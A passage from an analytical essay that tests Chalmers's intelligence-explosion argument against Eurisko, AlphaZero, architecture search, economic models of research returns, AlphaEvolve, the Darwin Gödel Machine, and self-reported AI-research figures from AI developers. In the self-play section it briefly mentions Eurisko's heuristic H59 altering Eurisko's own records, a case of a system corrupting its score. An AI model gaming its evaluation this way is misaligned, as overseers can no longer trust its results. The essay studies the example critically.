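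AutoML-Zero rediscovered linear models and then small neural networks, including the standard method of training them. Its best program distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with 84.06 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.22 for a simple network that people had designed and tuned. Both were far more primitive than the networks engineers used for images in 2020. Evolution did much better than random search on the harder tasks, so the method of design mattered. But that method never changed, because Real and colleagues wrote the code that copied and altered programs, and a program that was better at classifying images could not replace it.

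Some of the designs were useful beyond the original task. In the follow-up by Zoph and colleagues, a component that the program found using CIFAR-10 also worked on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. A network built from it classified 82.7 per cent correctly, 1.2 points above the best network designed by humans. So if H is accuracy on similar tasks, it rose. There was no sign of a rise in less closely related abilities, such as scientific or strategic ability.

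### Programs that play against themselves

The program that comes closest to satisfying Chalmers's premise about G is AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind presented in October 2017. It learned Go from the rules alone, without seeing any human games:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability. It also estimates who will win.
2. A search procedure uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations before each move. The result is a new set of probabilities, usually better than the network's own.
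3. The program plays whole games against itself using the search.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's probabilities and the winners of the games.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent.

In step 4, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible, along with a term that keeps the network's weights small:

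(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

Here z is the actual result of the game (1 or −1) and v is the network's prediction of it. The sum is over all moves a, where π(a) is the search's probability for a and p(a) is the network's. The first part penalises the network for errors in predicting the result, and the second for giving moves different probabilities from the search's.

The network learns from a search that always plays somewhat better than the network does alone. When training ended, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the network with search had 5,185. As the network improves, the search that relies on it also improves and produces better training examples. If G is playing strength and G′ is the strength of the next player that a system can produce, this is real feedback.

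The gains shrank, however. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. According to DeepMind, it took three days to surpass the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol (rated 3,739) and 21 days to reach the level of a stronger one called AlphaGo Master (4,858). It finished at 5,185. These dates give rough averages:

| Period | Elo points gained per day | Daily increase in the odds of beating a fixed opponent |
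|---|---|---|
| Days 3 to 21 | 62 | 43% |
| Days 21 to 40 | 17 | 10% |

Strict tracking fails whether we measure the gains in points or as ratios of odds. (Both measures assume that Elo describes the players correctly, which it doesn't if they beat one another in cycles.)

AlphaZero, which followed in December 2017, applied nearly the same method to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. At chess it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, which took about four hours. In a match of 100 games after training, it beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72. That is 64 per cent of the points, or an advantage of about 100 Elo. So the first 300,000 steps took AlphaZero from random moves to Stockfish's level, and the next 400,000 added roughly 100 points. (This is only an estimate, because the players had more time per move in the match than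 in the tests during training.)

A fixed game makes such a loop possible because its rules determine the exact result of every finished game with almost no computation, and a player can't change them as H59 changed Eurisko's records. But the rules also limit how far a player can improve. Chess and Go are finite games without chance or hidden information, so every position has a best result that a player can force and, as in noughts and crosses, nothing improves on perfect play. As a network approaches perfect play, the search has fewer mistakes to correct, and its advantage over the network disappears.

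Nobody knows how close AlphaGo Zero came to perfect play. Part of the flattening is probably due to the network's size, since the larger version ended up stronger than a smaller one that trained for three days. A bigger network can raise that limit, but no program can do better than perfect play. Strong Go programs later lost to weak opponents that played in unusual ways, so a very high rating doesn't mean that a program plays well in every position.

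Playing strength had no effect on other abilities. AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, and its chess network couldn't play Go. Only the learning procedure was general enough to work for all three games, but DeepMind's researchers had written it, and it didn't improve over the 700,000 steps of training. If H is any capacity outside chess, then playing chess well raised neither H nor H′.

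### Why the loops stayed narrow

The three kinds of program differ in which part improved and which part did the creating:

| Program | What improved | What created the next version | Change in gains | Effect outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Fleets, chip designs and some heuristics | Heuristics, with Lenat selecting and reorganising them | Unclear, though AM's success rate fell sharply | Little, even for real naval design |
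| Architecture search and AutoML-Zero | Networks and learning programs | A controller or evolutionary procedure that people had set up | No chain of designers to measure | Useful on similar tasks |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Playing strength | The player's own games, with a fixed training procedure | Shrank | None |

Shrinking gains explain why self-play levelled off, but they can't explain why architecture search stopped, because its first product couldn't design a second. None of these programs had any effect outside its task, which explains why none became important in the way Chalmers describes. But this didn't stop the loops, since self-play improved enormously while H stayed at zero.

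The most common reason seems to be that G was not the capacity to create systems with G. In every case, people supplied most of what turned one generation into the next, and that part improved only when they changed it. Self-play is a partial exception, because better players produced better training games. Self-play programs also improved by far the most, which suggests that the link between G and G′ matters as much as Chalmers's argument implies.

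The programs may also point to a trade-off between breadth and reliable scoring. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that AI-assisted discovery has advanced fastest where results can be checked formally, automatically and with little effort, as in mathematics and code. A new concept is much harder to evaluate, because its value may appear only in later work that it makes possible. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey that includes Eurisko, likewise concludes that self-improving systems need robust ways to evaluate themselves.

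AlphaZero had a very narrow task and a score that measured success perfectly, while Eurisko had a task broad enough to include its own heuristics, with a score that was easy to corrupt. Designing better designers is closer to Eurisko's problem than to AlphaZero's. The obvious score is how good a system's successors are at designing, but measuring that takes a lot of time and computation, as the arithmetic for 12,800 controllers shows. Three examples don't prove that this trade-off between a broad task and a reliable score is unavoidable. However, *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), a study of a coding agent that developed its own robot skills, also concludes that self-improvement loops depend on failures the system can represent and tests that can detect an improvement.

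These failures refute the claim that a program will set off an intelligence explosion as soon as it can improve itself or its products. A program in a narrow improvement loop can run for thousands of hours, surpass every human at its task and then level off. But we would expect the same failures whether an explosion is impossible or just requires abilities that these programs lacked, so they don't show which is true.

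Defenders of the argument can reply that none of these programs had the broad competence that Chalmers's original argument starts from. Eurisko couldn't program well enough to modify its own control code, and AlphaZero's chess network could only evaluate chess positions. Lenat also seems to have thought that breadth was missing. His next project, Cyc, was an attempt to give a computer a vast store of knowledge, and White_Flame says that Lenat originally intended it as an assistant to Eurisko.

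This reply is convincing as a defence of the original argument, but less so for the restated one, which was supposed to need only a single self-amplifying capacity. If amplification requires broad competence, then game playing, network design and perhaps even programming are too narrow to be G. The defender would have to choose something like the whole of AI research, which is much harder to measure and brings back some of the problems of "intelligence". The reply can at least be tested, because if it is right, systems with broader abilities, such as language models that write code, should get further in improving their successors than Eurisko or AlphaZero did.

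## Whether gains stay proportionate: evidence from the economics of research

AlphaGo Zero's gains shrank as it improved, but an intelligence explosion requires gains that don't shrink much. As evidence that they won't, Chalmers cites a small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person that made a large difference to what they designed. Economists have studied the closely related question of how much research each further improvement takes.

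### Gains that shrink

McDermott's objection concerned gains that shrink towards nothing. If every gain is half the one before, as in Chalmers's own example, progress levels off quickly:

| Generation | Gain | Level (humans = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 1.100 |
| 2nd | 5% | 1.155 |
| 3rd | 2.5% | 1.184 |
| 4th | 1.25% | 1.199 |
| 5th | 0.625% | 1.206 |
| Limit | – | 1.214 |

After five generations the machines have made nearly all the progress they will ever make. Chalmers's definitions exclude this series, but we can't tell from them whether real machines would follow it.

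If the gains shrink more slowly, the total improvement has no limit, but it may still come too slowly to matter. Suppose each generation's gain is 10 per cent divided by the generation's number, so the gains are 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines eventually pass every level, but a 100-fold improvement takes about 60 billion billion generations.

McDermott also argued that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that no single method has to be, because more intelligent systems will keep inventing better ones. Together with his point that evolution is unlikely to have reached an upper limit, this is a reasonable argument that much better designs exist. But the proportionality thesis depends on how hard those designs are to find, and they could get harder to find even if there are many of them.

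### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad calls Chalmers's comparison with Turing the "observational argument" and makes two objections to it. The comparison is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it can't show that high returns will last. It also switches from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. If the comparison is about design ability throughout, it is unclear that Turing's machines had any, or that the gap between him and an average person was small.

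Both objections seem right. In a footnote, Thorstad grants that it may be possible to restate the argument without general intelligence, citing Chalmers's paper. This concession does little to weaken his criticism, which is about growth. The restated argument relies on the same assumption about growth in its premise that G is self-amplifying.

He gives five reasons to doubt that assumption. One is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that growth often looks explosive for a while and then flattens. A model published in 1960 projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. The strength of evidence needed depends on the claim. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Chalmers needs only exponential growth,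 and only until machines are far above the human level, which is still a strong claim but much weaker than Bostrom's.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. For the two games, the linear result depends on the scale. They measured playing strength in Elo points, and each 400-point gain multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in odds.

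Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon now does. It has doubled every four to seven months, or grown about three- to eightfold a year. But the computing power used in training has grown four- or fivefold a year, and software has also become more efficient, so the horizon may have grown less than in proportion to what went into it. Chalmers's argument depends more on whether the gains are large enough to sustain the next round of research.

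His points about physical limits apply mainly to hardware. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces heat that is hard to remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits would slow an explosion that needed ever better chips. They matter less if the machines improve their software on existing chips, which is the case most economists who write about an intelligence explosion now study.

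The two remaining reasons, that ideas get harder to find and that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, also apply to software. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. His most relevant example comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at about the same rate only because companies put far more labour and money into research.

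Thorstad adds that ideas get harder to find because of the problem rather than the researchers, so replacing people with machines won't change this. He is probably right. But machines could change how much research gets done, and whether the growing difficulty stops an explosion depends on how the two effects compare.

### When progress accelerates although ideas get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that allows for both effects. Two recent papers apply it to AI: Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Leaving out a constant, the model is

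growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A halves the computing power needed for a given result. R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If doubling A lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers, then R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

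growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, which means that r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before. In general, a doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the previous one. The table sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
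|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 30 years |

At r = 1.2, even infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years, so the model must stop being accurate before then. The speed of the process also depends on β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last.

In the bottom row, progress slows down throughout, but software still becomes 1,000 times as efficient within 30 years. That fits Chalmers's timescale, since by "soon after" he means within decades. An r below 1 rules out acceleration but not a very large improvement.

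The model also changes what we should infer from the semiconductor figures. If the growth rate of A stays constant while effort rises, A must double r times for every doubling of R. Under Moore's law, the capacity of chips doubles about every two years, which makes about 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.

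Thorstad's best example of ideas getting harder to find is therefore also an example of very high returns to research. This doesn't mean chip design was close to exploding, because people did the research, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip did not double the number of engineers. A high r also may not last, since many forecasters think Moore's law is ending or already over. But a fall in research productivity doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. Thorstad notes that many arguments for the singularity already include such a fall in their models.

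### Generations and calendar time

The proportionality thesis compares each generation with the last, whereas r determines whether generations arrive faster or slower over time. Suppose r is 0.7 and a machine counts as a new generation only when its software is twice as efficient as its creator's. Efficiency then doubles with every generation, as the thesis requires, but each generation takes 23 per cent longer to arrive than the one before.

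The result is different if every generation gets the same budget to build its successor, say one year on the same chips. With r at 0.7 and β at 1, the first gain is 100 per cent, the second 77, the third 63 and the tenth 27. The percentage gain keeps falling, so strict tracking fails. With r above 1, it would rise.

The second way of counting is the better test of Chalmers's premise, because G′ has a definite value only when the budget is fixed. If G is software efficiency and the budget is a fixed amount of time on fixed chips, G strictly tracks G′ exactly when r is at least 1. This gives the proportionality thesis a number that researchers can try to estimate, which it lacked in 2010. Software efficiency also has a ratio scale, because "half the computing power" has a definite meaning.

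### Estimates of the return to research

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, the same method used for semiconductors above. They take both to triple every year, which gives an r of about 1. For effort, they rely on estimates that the number of staff at leading AI developers has grown two- or threefold a year and the number of chips about 3.3-fold.

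The estimates of efficiency vary much more. The table shows what r would be for each of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, if research effort triples every year:

| Estimate | Yearly growth in software efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.0 |
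| Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Anson Ho (2026) | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The first three rows cover only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, while the last two cover all of training. So part of the variation comes from measuring different things, but even the last two rows differ by a factor of almost two.

Two earlier works, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), examined past progress in software. Cunningham and colleagues cite both as finding that progress would not accelerate if the amount of research stayed fixed. In the notation used here, β is above 0, so improvements get harder to find. This doesn't mean that r is below 1, because r also accounts for the extra research that better AI would do. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI had fully automated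 AI research, in which case progress would accelerate if r exceeded 1.

Tadepalli objects that this kind of model treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. To avoid this, Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

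The tasks that still need people limit the whole process. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and its work is free and unlimited, research output can rise by at most a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6-fold if AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold if it can do nine-tenths. Thorstad's bottleneck argument uses a stricter version of the same idea. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't go any faster, the whole gets only ten times faster. The formula gives the same tenfold limit when σ is 0, which means that extra work on one task can't make up for any shortage in another. So the size of the bottleneck depends heavily on how flexible research is.

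An explosion on fixed chips then requires two returns to exceed 1. Research has to extend AI to new tasks quickly enough to keep raising the limit, and it has to raise efficiency quickly enough to supply the work. Neither can make up for a lack of the other. Tadepalli estimates both:

| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

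Both central estimates are above 1, but an explosion occurred in only 49 per cent of simulations that drew each input at random from its range of uncertainty. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of them. When Tadepalli sorted the simulations by the rate of efficiency progress, the share with an explosion rose from 0 per cent in the slowest fifth to 85 per cent in the fastest.

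The figure of 49 per cent mostly reflects how little anyone knows about that rate. The agreement between 1.07 and Cunningham and colleagues' 1 is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both calculations draw on much of the same literature. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon and on an assumption about how the lengths of research tasks are distributed, so it could change a lot if longer tasks are rarer or more common than assumed. We can't tell from present evidence whether the proportionality thesis holds for software efficiency.

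Algorithms have had plenty of room to improve so far. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. This doesn't show how much room is left, and Thorstad suggests that algorithms may already be close to the best achievable.

### Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop

AI researchers need chips to run on and chips for their experiments. Tadepalli's model covers only the chips they run on, so its 49 per cent figure doesn't account for a shortage of chips for experiments. If a laboratory doubles its AI researchers but not its chips for experiments, each researcher can run only half as many experiments.

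How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Perhaps better researchers could choose more informative experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones. Or research may need thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, as a haulage company needs drivers and lorries. Adding researchers would then achieve nothing without more chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the loop. When they accounted for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models, labour and computing power were needed in almost fixed proportions. The result therefore depends on whether progress requires experiments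 at that scale. Whitfill and Wu stress that their data are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Other evidence gives some support to the pessimistic version. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research and development computing power for final training runs. The rest went on work that did not directly produce a released model, so experiments clearly matter, though this doesn't show how many of them a better researcher would have needed. Gundlach and colleagues also find that software progress is faster at larger scale. If some improvements only help in larger training runs, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips won't benefit from them.

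More efficient software should relax the constraint somewhat. If training a model of a given ability takes half the computing power, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This helps only if the experiments produce ideas that also work in the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could test how far labour and chips can replace each other by giving research teams random amounts of each. They note that this would be expensive, and propose asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

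Even without a shortage of chips, the loop could stall if AI is good at improving only some parts of training. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power, and AI repeatedly halves the amount one of them needs. The total falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. Overall efficiency rises by 33 per cent, then 20, then 11, and never reaches twice its original level. The gains shrink much as McDermott described, even though AI doubles the efficiency of the process it improves every time. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and think it likely because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than others. Acceleration for a year or two would therefore be weak evidence that it will continue.

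### How strong the loop is now

AI has not yet taken over all AI research, so r alone doesn't determine whether progress is accelerating today. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links and multiply their strengths. Progress in software efficiency sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × extra research from better models × better models from more efficient software > 1

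Each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. They take the return to research, r, to be 1. For the last link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling training computation has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. The loop then sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by roughly 15 per cent.

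AI's actual contribution seems to be smaller. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even a fourfold speed-up in research over that period, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate, would be only about 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, research would have had to become more than nine times as productive. On these numbers, the loop has a little over half the required strength.

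The estimate is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may contribute more per point. In a July 2026 research note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. An r of 2 would push the result above 1.

The calculation does avoid one problem in Chalmers's version, because its result doesn't depend on the Capabilities Index's arbitrary zero and unit. If Epoch AI made every point half as large, doubling efficiency would add twice as many points, but each point would add half as much extra research, so the product of the three links would stay the same. To test whether software efficiency amplifies itself, researchers need ratio scales for efficiency and research effort, but not for intelligence.

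H doesn't share this advantage. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and their condition for the loop doesn't include the broad ones. Software efficiency could therefore accelerate while most of what people care about doesn't, for example if a lack of data limits progress in other fields. This is the correlation obstacle again, and their model can describe it but can't be used to estimate its size.

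Money could also make up for a weak software loop, since revenue from better models helps pay for more chips and data. Progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops, software and economic, add up to more than 1. If the software loop contributes a little over 0.5, the economic loops would have to supply the rest. Nobody has yet estimated whether they do, and they would probably work more slowly because factories and power stations take time to build. An explosion that relied on them would also be weaker evidence for Chalmers's premise, since buying chips is not an improvement in design.

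The weakest part of the calculation is the link between better models and extra research. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence of how strong this link is, because studies of how much AI helps researchers don't report results in a form that fits the calculation. They ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

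## Evidence from AI developers' own research

AI companies can directly observe how much extra research results from using better models, and some have begun to publish figures. But Chalmers's premise about G also requires that models better at AI research build proportionately better successors. Two working systems already carry out part of this process.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, uses language models to improve programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version automatically. The loop then runs like this:

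1. The system takes some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A Gemini model (Gemini is Google's family of language models) proposes changes to the code.
3. The scoring function runs the changed program.
4. The new version goes into the database, where later rounds can build on it.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on code that trains Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying big matrices, which chips split into tiles, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile size. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that this made the matrix multiplication code 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The search took days instead of the months engineers would have needed. Another rule it found, for assigning jobs to machines, recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing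 power in Google's data centres.

Gemini models have helped to speed up the training of Gemini models, which makes the next model cheaper to train but not more capable. Google could spend the saving on 1 per cent more training. That would add about 0.06 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 4.5 points per doubling of computation, so a loop like this would need a great many such savings to produce a noticeably better model.

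Novikov and colleagues also found some feedback in the other direction, since AlphaEvolve performs better with better underlying models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, gained nothing from larger ones. But their training result covers only one round of improvement, so it doesn't show whether a Gemini model trained with the faster code would find larger savings. People also still decide what counts as an improvement, because they write the scoring function. AlphaEvolve can revise some of the instructions in its own prompts, but it can't work on problems that need experiments done by hand.

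### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code. A coding agent is a language model together with a program that gives it instructions and tools. The system tests whether a rewrite helps, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to prove beforehand that it will.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent examined logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it took a coding test and joined the archive.

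The first agent solved 20 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had built more precise editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a problem and use a model to pick the best.

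All of these improvements were to the program around the language model. The model itself and the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed the same. (*Hyperagents* and *Gödel Agent*, two related systems mentioned in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.) When Zhang and colleagues gave the best agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent, while the original agent scored 19 per cent with the same model. The improvements therefore carried over to a better model, but people had to supply it.

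The best evidence of feedback comes from a control run in which the original agent did all the modifying, even if better agents appeared. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, and the full system finished with higher scores. This suggests that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving coding agents. The networks that Zoph and Le's program designed in 2016 had no such ability.

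Zhang and colleagues assume that coding scores reflect the ability to self-modify and don't measure that ability separately, so their results don't establish whether the feedback is proportionate. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a successor to their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Its developers had noticed that agents with high coding scores don't always have good descendants. If so, an agent can have a high G without a high G′, even when both consist of writing code.

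The gains also carried over unevenly between the two tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about double the original agent's 14.2 per cent, but the best agent from the Polyglot run scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with the original agent's 20 per cent.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Neither system produces a more capable language model. The evidence on whether AI can do this comes from the companies that train the models, and nearly all of it is self-reported.

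Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the 52-times figure is not a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

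This task comes close to measuring G, since finding faster ways to train models is part of AI research. The rise from 3 to 52 shows that G increased a great deal in less than a year, but not why. Most of Mythos Preview's advantage might come from earlier Claude models that helped to build it, or from people and extra chips, and Anthropic doesn't separate these causes.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, based on a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" work that reaches AL4, the level at which it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. At least 90 per cent was at the collaborative level or higher,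 and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

The index measures how work is divided between people and AI. A company could give a quarter of its tasks to AI and still progress at the same rate if the AI took as long as people do or if those tasks weren't limiting the pace of research.

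OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That figure measures how long the agents run, and they may spend some of that time on work that produces nothing useful.

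OpenAI's other figures are less impressive. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

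In "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But OpenAI reports that success rates on the tasks its researchers delegate generally rose between January and July. The two may be describing different sets of tasks. If Naam is right, the growth in agent hours reflects wider use more than better research ability, and G has hardly changed.

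Anthropic's own figures get smaller as they get closer to research progress:

| What Anthropic measured | Date | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of training code after Claude rewrites it | April 2026 | About 52 times |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8 times |
| Output with AI compared with output without it, as research staff estimate it | March 2026 | About 4 times |
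| Pace of research with AI compared with the pace without it | August 2026 | Less than 2 times |

The last row comes from Anthropic's August Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company believes AI makes its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, likewise reports no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. The rows don't contradict one another because they measure different things, but treating the 52 or the 8 as the strength of the loop would greatly overestimate it.

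### Perceived and measured speed-ups

The figure of 4 is the median estimate in a poll of 130 people, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. One reason to doubt the estimate is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took them 19 per cent longer with AI.

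In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, programmers from the original group instead took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part as they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks they expected AI to help with most.

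The 2025 result is out of date as an estimate of how much AI helps, but it is still good evidence that people can misjudge a speed-up by almost 40 percentage points, even just after doing the work. A company therefore can't rely on its researchers' own estimates of how much AI accelerates its research.

Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. As METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out, that conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its size and framing. It also noted that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, a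 possibility that Anthropic's argument did not account for.

### A project in which only some steps speed up

Even accurate measurements of single tasks can mislead about the whole process. AlphaEvolve made one piece of code 23 per cent faster, but training took only 1 per cent less time. If "23 per cent faster" means that the code does 1.23 times as much work per second, it saves about 19 per cent of its own running time, so it must originally have taken up about 5 per cent of the training time. Reducing its running time to zero would have shortened training by only about 5 per cent.

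Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If steps that take up a share p of the time become s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. Consider an invented research project that takes 100 days. One AI system writes code 50 times as fast as a person and analyses results 5 times as fast, and its successor is twice as fast again at both:

| Step | Days without AI | Days with the first system | Days with its successor |
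|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question and designing experiments | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Writing code | 30 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Running experiments on the available chips | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Analysing results | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewing code and conclusions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 62.6 | 61.3 |

The first system makes coding 50 times as fast and the project 1.6 times as fast. Its successor does the same tasks twice as well but speeds up the project by only another 2 per cent. If G is speed at coding and analysis, G has doubled while the ability to produce the next system has barely changed, so strict tracking fails.

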